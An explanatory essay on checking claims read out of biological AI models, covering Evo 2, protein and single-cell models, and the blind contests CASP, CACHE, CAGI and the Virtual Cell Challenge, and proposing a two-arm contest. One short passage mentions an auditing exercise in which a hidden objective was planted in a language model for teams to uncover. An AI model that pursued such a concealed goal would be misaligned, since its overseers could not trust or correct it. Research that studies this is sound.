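Evo 2 is a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all kinds of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports internal features for several known genomic structures, including the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and prophages, which are viral DNA inserted in bacterial genomes. Goodfire's *interpreting evo 2* explains that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained on layer 26 and that researchers validated many features against established biological concepts. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* covers 100 bacterial genomes and ranks features by how well they match known labels.

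Researchers used Evo 2 with other predictive models to generate DNA with chosen patterns of accessibility, and laboratory experiments confirmed the patterns. The experiments tested the model's outputs, so they don't show that any of its features is correctly named.

Independent researchers have tested the prophage feature on other genomes. *LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prophages, used Evo 2 and its published SAE on every genome in its test set. The feature activated cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere. The benchmark's score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares true and false positives ($TP$, $FP$) with true and false negatives ($TN$, $FN$):

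$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. If 100 of 1,000 stretches of DNA are prophages, and a detector finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 30 others, its MCC is about 0.67. The detector is right 94 per cent of the time, but always answering "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time. On average, the Evo 2 feature scored 0.636, and a classifier trained on Evo 2 to find prophages scored 0.680.

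The result partly supports the feature's name, since the feature scores far above chance and not much below a classifier built for the task. However, a biologist who found it active in a new genome would still have to check before concluding that a virus was there. The examples the developers displayed showed less of this variation than the tests on many genomes did.

### Circuits and maps of unlabelled proteins

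The AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech traces circuits, the paths along which features in successive layers influence one another. Its method, ProtoMech, replaces parts of ESM-2 with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, not just its activations. The lab found circuits for several things already known about proteins, such as a short motif in the active site of protein kinases and the binding site for NADP+.

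The lab also compared mutations in GB1, a small protein. A mutation that improves the protein's function activated an additional feature related to stability, and one that destroys its function switched off most of the circuit. The lab presents this as an explanation of the mutations' effects. But it chose mutations whose effects it already knew, and a damaging mutation might switch off the circuit simply because the sequence no longer resembles natural ones. A stronger test would use the circuit to predict the effects of unmeasured mutations, then measure them. The lab describes discovery as a future goal, and notes that people can interpret features only as far as their biological knowledge allows.

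ESM Atlas organises 6.8 billion protein sequences by their internal representations in a language model called ESMC. Biohub (2026) says the atlas reveals relations missing from databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. This claim about the world could be false, since two proteins can have similar representations without sharing an ancestor. Biohub doesn't mention any test of these links in its announcement. Biologists could look for shared active sites in experimentally determined structures, or check whether the unlabelled enzymes cut DNA.

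For the laboratory experiments in the same announcement, researchers used ESMFold2, the structure prediction program built on ESMC, to design small proteins that bind to five targets involved in cancer and immunity. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 per cent of the compact designs and 15 to 29 per cent of the antibody-based designs bound. The model's designs performed impressively, but these results don't show that the relations in the atlas are real.

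### Little regulatory logic in single-cell models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. It examines whether Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity in about 30 million individual cells, represent which transcription factors control which genes, or only which genes tend to be active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so an analyst who mistook shared activity for control would draw false conclusions about regulation from the models.

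One researcher trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and looked at the 20 genes that activated each feature most strongly. In at least one of five databases, 52 per cent of the Geneformer features and 31 per cent of the scGPT features matched a known gene set. He then tested Geneformer on existing data from an experiment in which researchers had used CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time.

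1. He chose 100 of these genes. For 48 of them, a database called TRRUST lists the genes that they regulate.
2. For each, he compared the features' activity in 20 cells where the gene had been turned down with their activity in normal cells.
3. For the 48 transcription factors, he checked whether the features that changed were associated with the factor's known targets.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6 per cent. The criterion for success was at least 30 per cent.

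He also trained SAEs on cells from several tissues, in case the first set, all from one leukaemia cell line, lacked variety. The number of matching factors rose to five, but none of the original three was among them. If each factor had a 5 per cent chance of a spurious match, two or three matches would be expected and five or more would occur about 9 per cent of the time, so the matches may all be noise.

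Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer. His second experiment makes it less likely that the choice of cells explains the result, but the cause could also be TRRUST, which he acknowledges contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, or the SAE, since he tried only one size. Running the same test directly on the cells' measured gene activity would help, because no model could pass if turning down a factor hardly changes its listed targets in these cells.

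His other criteria show why it helps to define success precisely beforehand. One required at least half of the features to be trackable across layers. Only 2 to 3 per cent of features matched the direction of a feature in the next layer, but he counted the criterion as exceeded because nearly all features tended to be active with some feature in a later layer. Another required a tenth of the unlabelled features to form clusters. Only 2 to 3 per cent did, but he counted this as partly met because most belonged to larger modules. He discloses both substitutions, so readers can judge them.

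### The cases side by side

The table includes Goodfire's fragment-length study for comparison.

| Case | Checked against known biology | New claim | Test of the new claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPNet | Known motifs | One-way cooperation between factors | New CRISPR edits | Supported |
| Antibiotic rationales (outputs only) | – | A class of compounds kills resistant bacteria | 283 compounds, then mice | Supported for one class |
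| Missing protein labels | Swiss-Prot labels | Binding sites for sugar and magnesium | None | Open |
| Nanobody stability | Known stabilising parts | Further stabilising amino acids | None reported | Open |
| Evo 2 prophage feature | Known prophages | None | – | Partly held up on other genomes |
| ProtoMech | Known motifs and mutations | None | – | Matched |
| ESM Atlas | – | Links between gene-editing enzymes | None reported | Open |
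| Geneformer | Known gene sets and regulatory targets | None | – | Gene sets often matched, regulatory targets rarely |
| Fragment length | – | Short DNA fragments mark Alzheimer's disease | 25 people from another cohort | Weakly supported |

Published cases like these over-represent successes, so the table can't show how often readouts hold up. Researchers usually test only their most promising claims in a laboratory, and failed experiments are harder to publish. Suppose researchers test 50 readouts and 10 succeed. If they publish nine of the successes but only eight of the 40 failures, readers will see a success rate of 53 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent. Companies that sell interpretability services or release models have another reason to advertise successes. Kendiukhov's preprint is unusual because its main finding is that a criterion wasn't met.

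## How blind assessment works in protein structure prediction

Researchers usually decide which tests of a readout to publish. Groups that enter CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, don't have that choice, because the organisers publish every group's predictions and scores. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994, and it has run every two years since, according to UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold*. Entrants submit predicted structures, not readouts, but the organisers have developed rules over three decades to prevent errors that can also affect tests of readouts.

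### The procedure

The description of the latest round, CASP17, by CASP (2026) sets out these steps.

1. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, offer it as a target. They keep the data confidential until the predictions are in, which rules out papers, preprints, conference talks and release in the Protein Data Bank (PDB).
2. From late April to the end of July, the organisers publish the targets' sequences.
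3. Groups send in models, which give the position of each atom, before each target's deadline. They can submit up to five models of a target, must mark one as their first choice, and estimate how accurate each part is. Some entrants are servers, programs that answer without human help and have only about three days.
4. The laboratories give the organisers the measured structures.
5. Independent assessors, with a separate team for each category, compare the models with the measurements. They can't compete in the category they judge, and entrants mustn't contact them directly.
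6. The organisers post all predictions and scores online. Groups must describe their methods in an abstract, or they get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. A special issue of the journal *Proteins* follows.

In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries submitted over 128,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). The assessors scored them on 101 targets from 56 experimental groups.

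### The GDT_TS score

The best-known CASP score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It compares the positions of the alpha carbons, one atom in the backbone of each amino acid. A program lays the model over the measured structure and counts the alpha carbons that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. For each cut-off, it looks for the overlay that brings the most atoms within that distance. If $P_d$ is the percentage of alpha carbons within $d$ ångströms, then

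$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Suppose a protein has ten amino acids and the same overlay is best for every cut-off. The ten errors are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 3.6, 5.0 and 12.0 ångströms.

| Cut-off (ångströms) | Alpha carbons within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 8 | 9 | 90 |

The GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages, which here is 67.5 out of 100. As a rough guide, a model that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold, and one that scores about 90 is comparable with a structure determined by experiment.

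An older measure, the root mean square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error. In this example it is 4.4 ångströms. If the worst amino acid were off by 30 ångströms instead of 12, the RMSD would rise to 9.8 ångströms, but the GDT_TS would still be 67.5. One badly placed tail therefore has only a limited effect on a good model's GDT_TS.

GDT_TS is less useful for comparing very accurate models. An alpha carbon 0.9 ångströms out of place counts the same as one placed exactly, so a model with errors of that size everywhere would score 100. The score also leaves out side chains, which matter when fitting a drug into a protein. For complexes of several chains, the assessors use other measures, including an F1 score for the contacts between chains.

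### What the rules prevent

Keeping targets confidential prevents the simplest kind of leakage, because a network can't have trained on an unreleased structure. But it can still have trained on a close relative of the target, the problem that inflated the scores of drug-binding programs. CASP17 therefore requested many targets without known relatives. It also planned a shorter deadline for RNA because laboratories can now solve some RNA structures quickly.

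The deadline and the publication of all results prevent selective reporting. A company that tests its program on old structures can leave out the ones it gets wrong, but in CASP it has to submit its predictions before the answers are public. Even with the limit of five models, a group whose attempts each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success would succeed at least once 83 per cent of the time. The public ranking for 2024, CASP's *TS Analysis*, therefore lets readers compare groups either on their first choices or on their best models.

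*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that two teams, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, came top when the assessors counted each group's best model. Their lead was smaller when the assessors counted only the model each group ranked first, because the two teams had no strong advantage in recognising which of their models was best. Someone who wants to use a prediction also has to choose a model without knowing the true structure.

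Groups can still skip targets they expect to get wrong. A common way to rank groups uses z-scores, the number of standard deviations a model's score is above or below the average for its target. If the models of one target average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 85 has a z-score of 1.5. Kryshtafovych explains that for the 2016 round, the organisers first removed models two or more standard deviations below the average and recalculated the scores, then raised all negative z-scores to zero to avoid punishing groups for trying new methods. A group gains nothing by skipping a hard target when the organisers add up these scores, but it could gain if they averaged only the targets it attempted.

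CASP is less strict about when measures are chosen. Assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add new ones after the predictions arrive. As safeguards, they don't compete in the category they assess, and where possible they also report results on the old criteria, so readers can see whether a new measure changed the ranking.

The choice of threshold can change how good the results look. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules on proteins with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Specialists in the field usually count an error below 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a threshold of 1 ångström is more realistic for a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and by that standard about half of the predictions were inadequate.

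Servers face an even stricter test than human entrants because their developers have to settle the whole method before a target arrives, much as researchers do when they preregister an analysis. Human entrants can adjust their approach to each protein, and for much of CASP's history, groups that used human judgement did better than servers. But in 2024, a server from the Yang lab was the best single entrant on individual proteins, as measured by GDT_TS.

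### From stagnation to AlphaFold2

In the early rounds, assessors mainly asked whether the methods were useful at all. Progress then stalled on the hardest proteins, those with no relative of known structure to use as a template. From 2006 to 2016, the best group's median GDT_TS on these proteins never rose much above 40 out of 100.

In 2018, the first version of AlphaFold raised that median to about 59. According to the organisers' CASP call for targets, this was the first round in which groups computed the folds of most proteins correctly. Two years later, DeepMind reported that AlphaFold2 had a median of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest ones. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult said the result was so close to the experimental limit "that it was just astonishing". An abstract for CASP's own grant from around that time, which mentions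 COVID-19 virus proteins, still described models as "seldom competitive with experiment".

The 2020 result was convincing partly because DeepMind didn't choose the proteins, the main score or the judges, and had to submit its predictions before the structures were public. A program without real predictive ability would almost certainly have scored far lower, as every other program had for more than two decades. In Deborah Mayo's terms, the claim that AlphaFold2 could predict the structures of single proteins had passed a severe test. The result covered only that kind of problem, though, and in later rounds deep learning performed differently on others.

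In 2022, the large improvement was in predicting complexes, which consist of several protein chains. Groups adapted AlphaFold2 to predict how the chains fit together, though their predictions were probably still less accurate than experiments.

### The plateau of 2024

Single proteins hardly improved between 2022 and 2024, even though Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 during the 2024 round. The best models per target had already reached a median GDT_TS above 90 in 2020. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no fold was beyond the entrants as a group, and calls the problem of single-domain folds nearly solved. (A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit.)

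Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the plateau to experimental error, because predictions for most proteins probably agree with experiment as closely as that error allows. The best scores stayed about the same while the number of poor ones fell, which supports this explanation. In three cases, an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structure. Large proteins remained harder to predict. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins whose best model scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

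These medians describe the best model that any group submitted for each target. No single group did as well, and a biologist who doesn't know the true structure can't pick the best of a hundred groups' models. CASP therefore also tests how well people and programs judge accuracy. In 2024, the organisers gave entrants about 8,040 models of each target, made by a team called MassiveFold, and asked them to find the most accurate. They compared each choice with the best available model using LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 based on distances between nearby atoms. On targets where the models varied in quality, the models chosen by AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates scored a median of only about 0.02 below the best available. For the best independent methods, the gap was about 0.05. AlphaFold2 ranked its own models of single proteins quite well, but independent methods for judging complexes did less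 well.

Predictions were much less reliable for complexes than for single proteins. More than 30 per cent of the complexes were very difficult to predict, especially those in which an antibody binds another molecule, and each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. Antibody complexes are hard to predict because the antibody and the molecule it binds haven't evolved together, so programs can't use matching mutations as a clue.

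One team, kozakovvajda, did much better on antibodies, with a success rate above 60 per cent. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* treats this as a sign that methods outside the AlphaFold family may help. Kryshtafovych and colleagues are more cautious. Kozakovvajda started with a traditional method that uses physics to fit two proteins together, but refined the results with versions of AlphaFold, so it isn't clear which part accounted for its success. There were also only eight antibody targets. Five successes out of eight would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 91 per cent for the true success rate.

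### RNA and drug molecules

Blind results contradicted some researchers' claims that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA too. According to CASP's call for targets, deep learning was "usually no better than classical approaches" in the 2024 round and a later Kaggle contest. Both kinds of method failed badly on molecules that had no relative with a known structure.

The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets. The models reproduced most of the standard base pairs, which form the double helix, but did very poorly on unusual pairs, which help determine the rest of the shape. For one RNA, the model closest to the measured structure got nearly all the standard pairs right but none of the six unusual ones. The best group combined a traditional method with AlphaFold 3.

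Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training data. The PDB released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The finding applies to the programs that entered that year, and the organisers say new ones are appearing quickly. But it shows why a blind test is useful when published claims are strong.

The 2024 results for drug-like molecules are probably less impressive than they look. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a comparison, beat every entrant and did far better than a traditional program. But of the 228 complexes in the four data sets, 189 involved the same protein, autotaxin, so the test contained much less independent information than its size suggests. The PDB already had structures of these well-known drug targets, some with similar molecules attached.

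Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor. The best had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.42 with the measurements. If no two molecules had the same strength, this would mean ordering 71 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with half by guessing. The organisers then gave the groups the measured structures and let them try again, but this didn't help, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main obstacle.

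Proteins that switch between shapes were difficult too. The assessors counted five of ten such targets as partial successes, but groups predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one. That protein had distant relatives in the PDB with a similar shape.

### CASP17

The organisers designed the 2026 round around these failures. It had categories for immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, molecules that take several shapes, and difficult proteins such as very large ones. CASP (2026) lists 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets.

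The organisers also made the test more realistic. Laboratories often don't know how many copies of each chain a complex contains, but earlier rounds had given entrants this number. In 2024 the organisers withheld it for the first time, and many groups still worked it out correctly for about 70 per cent of the complexes, usually by looking at related ones. CASP17 again released each protein without the number, then released the complexes a second time with it.

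Predictions closed on 11 September 2026, and the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. The organisers planned to post the assessment on the CASP website the day before the conference.

Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that researchers from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in an international protein structure prediction competition. The categories they won included single proteins, protein complexes, immune complexes and estimates of accuracy. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results.

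The supercomputing centre, which was part of the team, supplied the information, and the dispatch gives ranks but no scores. In 2024 a group could rank highly on complexes while getting most of the hardest ones wrong, so a first place in 2026 doesn't show that anyone has solved immune complexes. To judge that, readers need the assessors' scores and the number of targets. The journal articles will take longer, as the overview of the 2024 round appeared in the January 2026 issue of *Proteins*, more than a year after predictions closed.

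### Dependence on donated targets and money

CASP can only test predictions on targets that laboratories give it. The first sixteen rounds had 1,300 targets, about 80 per round, and the organisers divide each round's targets among several categories, so a category can be small. The 2024 round had eight antibody complexes and ten proteins with several shapes. The targets also aren't a random sample of nature, because laboratories choose which molecules to study and whether to offer them. Donors have to delay publishing and gain little except an invitation to co-author an article.

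The measured structures may not be fully independent of the programs. Crystallographers often start from an AlphaFold prediction when they work out a structure, and some of the prediction's small errors could remain in the final structure. If so, AlphaFold and programs built on it would score slightly too well.

CASP's funding is another weak point. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a US National Institutes of Health grant record, lists an award of $638,990 for 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. Google DeepMind then helped fill the gap with a one-time gift. The gift is awkward because the company's programs are central to the contest and its employee John Jumper sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. Entrants can't judge their own category, which limits what a sponsor could gain. But a single gift doesn't secure future rounds, and a company could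 decide that it no longer needs an outside test.

### Targets chosen because AlphaFold 3 fails

The call for targets for CASP17 includes a rule of thumb. If AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of a structure, it probably isn't hard enough for CASP, and "If it struggles, we want it." This is a sensible way to use a small supply of targets, but it makes comparisons with AlphaFold 3 unfair to it.

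Suppose AlphaFold 3 gets 70 of 100 complexes right, and a new program also gets 70 right, but not the same 70. The organisers then select the 30 that AlphaFold 3 got wrong.

| | All 100 complexes | The 30 that AlphaFold 3 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 70 right | 0 right |
| New program | 70 right | 10 right |

The new program is no better overall, but it wins 10 to 0 on the selected targets. In practice the selection is much looser, since laboratories don't always follow the rule and a high-quality model isn't always correct, but the bias is in the same direction. It also affects comparisons over time, because scores could be lower in 2026 than in 2024 due to harder targets rather than worse programs. The organisers could remove the bias by including some targets that nobody had checked with AlphaFold 3.

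### Accuracy without explanation

CASP scores how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one, and a group gets no extra credit for understanding why a protein folds as it does.

A ranking doesn't show why one program beat another. Entrants differ in the related sequences they collect, the number of models they generate, the versions of AlphaFold they use and how they choose which model to rank first, and a winning group may have changed all of these at once. The organisers partly address this by running standard programs, such as AlphaFold 3 and an AlphaFold2 server, on the same targets as a baseline.

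In 2024, the CASP organizers tried to test the steps of prediction separately. They gave every group the same MassiveFold models, so that any difference would come from how groups selected or improved them. In another exercise, they required every group to use the same set of related sequences. The shared models helped some weaker groups but generally didn't lead to more accurate predictions. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the extra exercises taught the assessors little about single proteins, because few groups took part and the designs had flaws.

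## Could blind assessment be applied to claims read out of models?

CASP works because every entrant has the same task, predicting where a protein's atoms are, and people largely agree on how to score the predictions. Laboratories also keep solving new structures, and enough of them are willing to keep a structure secret for a few months.

Research on readouts has none of CASP's advantages. One analyst claims that short DNA fragments mark Alzheimer's disease, another that a patch of cortex responds to birthdays, and no single score can be used to judge both claims. Usually no laboratory is about to publish the answer, because nobody had asked the question before the claim was read out of a network. Organisers of other contests have found ways to do without some of these advantages.

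### CACHE pays for the answers

CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-Finding Experiments, tests how well teams can find molecules that bind to a protein involved in disease. The Canadian non-profit Conscience runs it. Li, Ackloo and colleagues point out in *CACHE Challenge #1* that the teams make their predictions before anyone generates the data, so nobody has to keep an answer secret. Each challenge has five steps.

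1. Applicants describe their methods, and each scores five other applications without knowing whose they are. The organisers invite about 25 teams.
2. Each team picks up to 100 molecules from a commercial catalogue.
3. The organisers buy the molecules, and a laboratory with no stake in the methods tests them.
4. Teams with promising molecules choose up to 50 similar ones for a second round, which helps to catch flukes.
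5. A committee of industry scientists scores the evidence for each molecule and how new it is.

The hit rates are low.

| Challenge and target | Molecules tested | Share that bound in the first round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a Parkinson's disease protein | 1,955 | 3.7% | Seven families of molecules confirmed in two kinds of test |
| 2, a coronavirus protein | 1,957 | 0.7% | Seven promising molecules |
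| 3, another coronavirus protein | 1,739 | 1.6% | Several good binders, nearly all of a known type |
| 4, a cancer drug target | 1,688 | 0.6% | Two clearly confirmed, one of them new |

The figures for the second challenge come from Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025) and Conscience (2026). The laboratories used different tests and thresholds, so the rates are only roughly comparable. *The Last Mile Problem* notes that published searches of this kind often report hit rates above 20 per cent, and attributes much of this to failed searches going unpublished. CACHE's rates include failed searches, but its targets are also unusually hard.

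In the third challenge, the organisers asked for something new. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 85 per cent of the molecules the teams chose were unlike published ones. But of the 28 that went on to the second round, 27 contained the same chemical core as known binders. The committee gave only four hits any credit for novelty, and three of those had the familiar core too. The fourth was clearly new, but the team chose follow-up molecules that weren't close relatives of it, so the second round couldn't confirm it. Conscience nevertheless summarises the challenge as having found four chemically novel molecules, which shows that experts can describe the same result quite differently even when they have a written scoring scheme.

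CACHE also merges all the teams' molecules into one list and asks every team to pick out the ones that bind. This separates the ability to recognise a good molecule from the luck of having proposed one. In the fourth challenge, only three of the 1,688 molecules were active, and CACHE dropped the exercise because three were too few to rank the teams.

### CAGI waits for the answers

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) applied CASP's procedure to genetic variants, which are differences in DNA between people. Teams receive genetic data and predict unpublished measurements, such as how active a mutated enzyme is. Independent assessors then score the anonymous predictions. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* (Jain, Bakolitsa and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first decade, in which teams made 738 submissions to 50 challenges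 over five rounds.

They reanalysed ten challenges on variants that change one amino acid in a protein. The best methods' predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measurements, compared with 0.36 for an older program, PolyPhen-2. But the methods were poor at predicting the actual values, with larger errors on average than if they had given every variant the mean of the measurements. In one challenge, a leading method predicted that 15 variants would leave an enzyme with less than 15 per cent of its normal activity, a level associated with a rare disease. It was right about 12 of them, but it missed 28 of the 40 variants that were below that level.

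In almost every case, the leading methods' predictions were also closer to one another than to the experimental results. Organisers who can't afford a laboratory therefore shouldn't use a panel of networks to judge whether a claim is true.

One CAGI challenge didn't need a laboratory to withhold results. In May 2018, the organisers recorded predictions from 26 groups for nearly every possible variant of this kind, then scored them on the variants that two medical databases labelled as harmful or harmless by the end of 2020. The selected methods reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92 for the variants with confident labels. This approach is inexpensive, but some of the new labels may rest partly on the programs under test, because clinical guidelines count a computer's prediction as weak evidence that a variant is harmful.

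CAGI has also solved part of the problem of vague claims. *Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods for rare disease diagnosis* describes a challenge on families with undiagnosed rare diseases, in which teams had to name the variant they thought responsible and state the probability that they were right. A team that hedged by naming many variants had to report its low confidence in each.

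### The Virtual Cell Challenge and its scores

Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge asks teams to predict how turning down one gene changes the activity of all the others. For the first contest, in 2025, the institute turned down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and kept some of the results secret. More than 300 teams made final submissions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models didn't consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. A regression model first described in 1970 led for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top of* (2025).

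Entrants also disputed the scoring. One score, the perturbation discrimination score, checks whether the predicted effect of turning down a gene is closer to that gene's real effect than to the effects of other genes. It measures closeness by adding up the differences across all genes. Let $\hat{y}_g$ be the predicted change in gene $g$ and $y_g$ the real one. If a team multiplies its predictions by a large number $c$, then for every gene with a non-zero prediction

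$$|c\,\hat{y}_g - y_g| = c\,|\hat{y}_g| - \text{sign}(\hat{y}_g)\,y_g$$

The term with $c$ is the same whichever real effect the prediction is compared with, so only the signs of the predictions affect which real effect is closest. For example, suppose a team predicts that two genes will change by 0.2 and 0.1, and they actually change by 2 and 1. Another gene's real effect on the same two genes is 0.1 and 0. The prediction is at a distance of 0.2 from this wrong effect and 2.7 from the right one, so it fails. If the team multiplies its prediction by 100, the distances become 29.9 and 27, and the prediction passes although it is now ten times too large.

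gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, a blog post from the last weeks of the contest, reports that such transformations multiplied some teams' scores, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models. A second score, the average error, should have punished inflated predictions. But almost every model did worse on it than the baseline, and the rules set no further penalty for that, so teams could ignore it. The institute didn't want to change the rules midway. It added a separate prize based on seven measures, and its organisers defend the winners on the grounds that they also had to capture real biology to do well on a third score.

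Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a harder task, with six cell types that teams had never seen perturbed, and a score combining six measures. The organisers used three of the cell types for a public leaderboard and held back the other three for the final test. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won using its own atlas of gene experiments in more than 200 cell lines. The Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives Illumina's score as 0.4399, and its headline attributes the top seven places to the use of real experiments. The rules allowed any data, so the ranking partly reflects who had the most relevant measurements.

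### Planting the answer in the model

The organisers of a blind assessment can also create the secret answer themselves. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model and asked teams to find it. An exercise like this needs no laboratory, and its organisers know the right answer for certain.

But the answer is a fact about the model. A team that reads "fingers" out of a fish classifier would pass such a test, since the classifier does use fingers. Planting can still help to test claims about the world. Organisers could put a false pattern in the training data, such as a link between a disease and the storage time of blood samples, and count how many teams report it as biology.

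### A contest with two arms

An assessment of claims about the world should start in a field where one experiment can check many claims. Experiments that turn down genes are a good candidate, because each one measures thousands of possible effects. The contest below would also test whether looking inside a network helps.

1. A laboratory agrees to turn down several hundred genes in a kind of cell that nobody has studied this way, and to keep the results secret until the deadline.
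2. The organisers train a network on existing data and give all teams those data and the network's predictions.
3. They draw lots to divide the teams into two arms. Teams in the readout arm can also inspect the network's weights and activations. Teams in the rival arm can use statistics, published research and the network's outputs, but can't look inside.
4. Each team submits ten claims in a fixed form, which names the quantity, the conditions, the direction, a range for the size of the effect, and the probability that the claim is right. For example: "In these cells, turning down gene A lowers the activity of gene B by 20 to 60 per cent. Probability 0.6."
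5. Two referees, who don't know which arm a claim came from, each write down how they would test it. If their tests differ, the team gets one chance to reword the claim. A claim that is still vague counts as wrong, because otherwise vagueness would cost nothing.
6. The laboratory releases its results, and the organisers publish every claim and its score.

The same form of blind assessment would suit other fields. Hospitals could supply blood samples whose diagnoses are unpublished, and brain-imaging groups could scan new volunteers. Claims about patients would need a forecast like the one worked out earlier for fragment length.

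The scoring has to discourage teams from claiming what everyone knows. Before the deadline, the organisers could publish a simple program that gives each possible claim a baseline probability $q$, based on how often similar effects occurred in earlier experiments. If a team gives its claim a probability $p$, it scores $\ln(p/q)$ when the claim is right and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ when it is wrong.

| Claim | Baseline probability | Team's probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
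|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 0.10 | 0.60 | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.69 |

A team can't raise its expected score by stating a probability it doesn't believe, and a safe claim adds almost nothing to the score. For the main comparison between the arms, the organisers would use the simpler hit rate, but admit only claims with a baseline below 0.2.

The Virtual Cell Challenge suggests testing the rules before the contest opens. The organisers should score random claims and inflated predictions themselves, and fix the rules if these score well. They should also include random claims in the contest, because nearly everything in a cell is slightly connected to everything else, so random claims may often pass. If 14 per cent of them do, a hit rate of 15 per cent is barely better than chance.

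### How many claims it would take

Suppose that 30 per cent of the claims in the readout arm are right and 15 per cent of those in the rival arm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.21+0.1275)}{0.0225}\approx 118$$

claims, or roughly 120. Smaller differences and lower hit rates need many more.

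| Hit rate, readout arm | Hit rate, rival arm | Claims per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 120 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 1,500 |

The hit rates in the last row are similar to CACHE's. At those rates, each arm would need nearly as many molecules as a whole CACHE challenge tests, even if readouts doubled the success rate. So the contest only makes sense where a sizable share of claims is likely to be right.

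The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but a good team will tend to be right more often on all its claims. With ten claims per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each arm needs 1.9 times as many claims, or about 225 from 23 teams. The two arms together would need 46 teams, twice the number in each of the first four CACHE challenges.

### Objections

Testing is expensive and slow. CACHE buys and tests well over a thousand molecules per challenge. Its fifth challenge began in December 2023 and had no results until August 2026, when many of the methods were out of date. Gene experiments are quicker and can test hundreds of claims at once, though a fault in the experiment would affect all of them. Delay also matters less for a claim than for a program, because a claim about two genes is still worth knowing after the network that suggested it is obsolete.

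Research on Alzheimer's disease and blood probably doesn't have 240 claims worth testing, and critics can object that no other field does either. Organisers could add up results over several rounds or fields, as long as both arms get the same questions in each. CAGI's reviewers averaged over very different challenges in this way, but the correlations they averaged ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so an average could hide that readouts work well in one field and fail in another.

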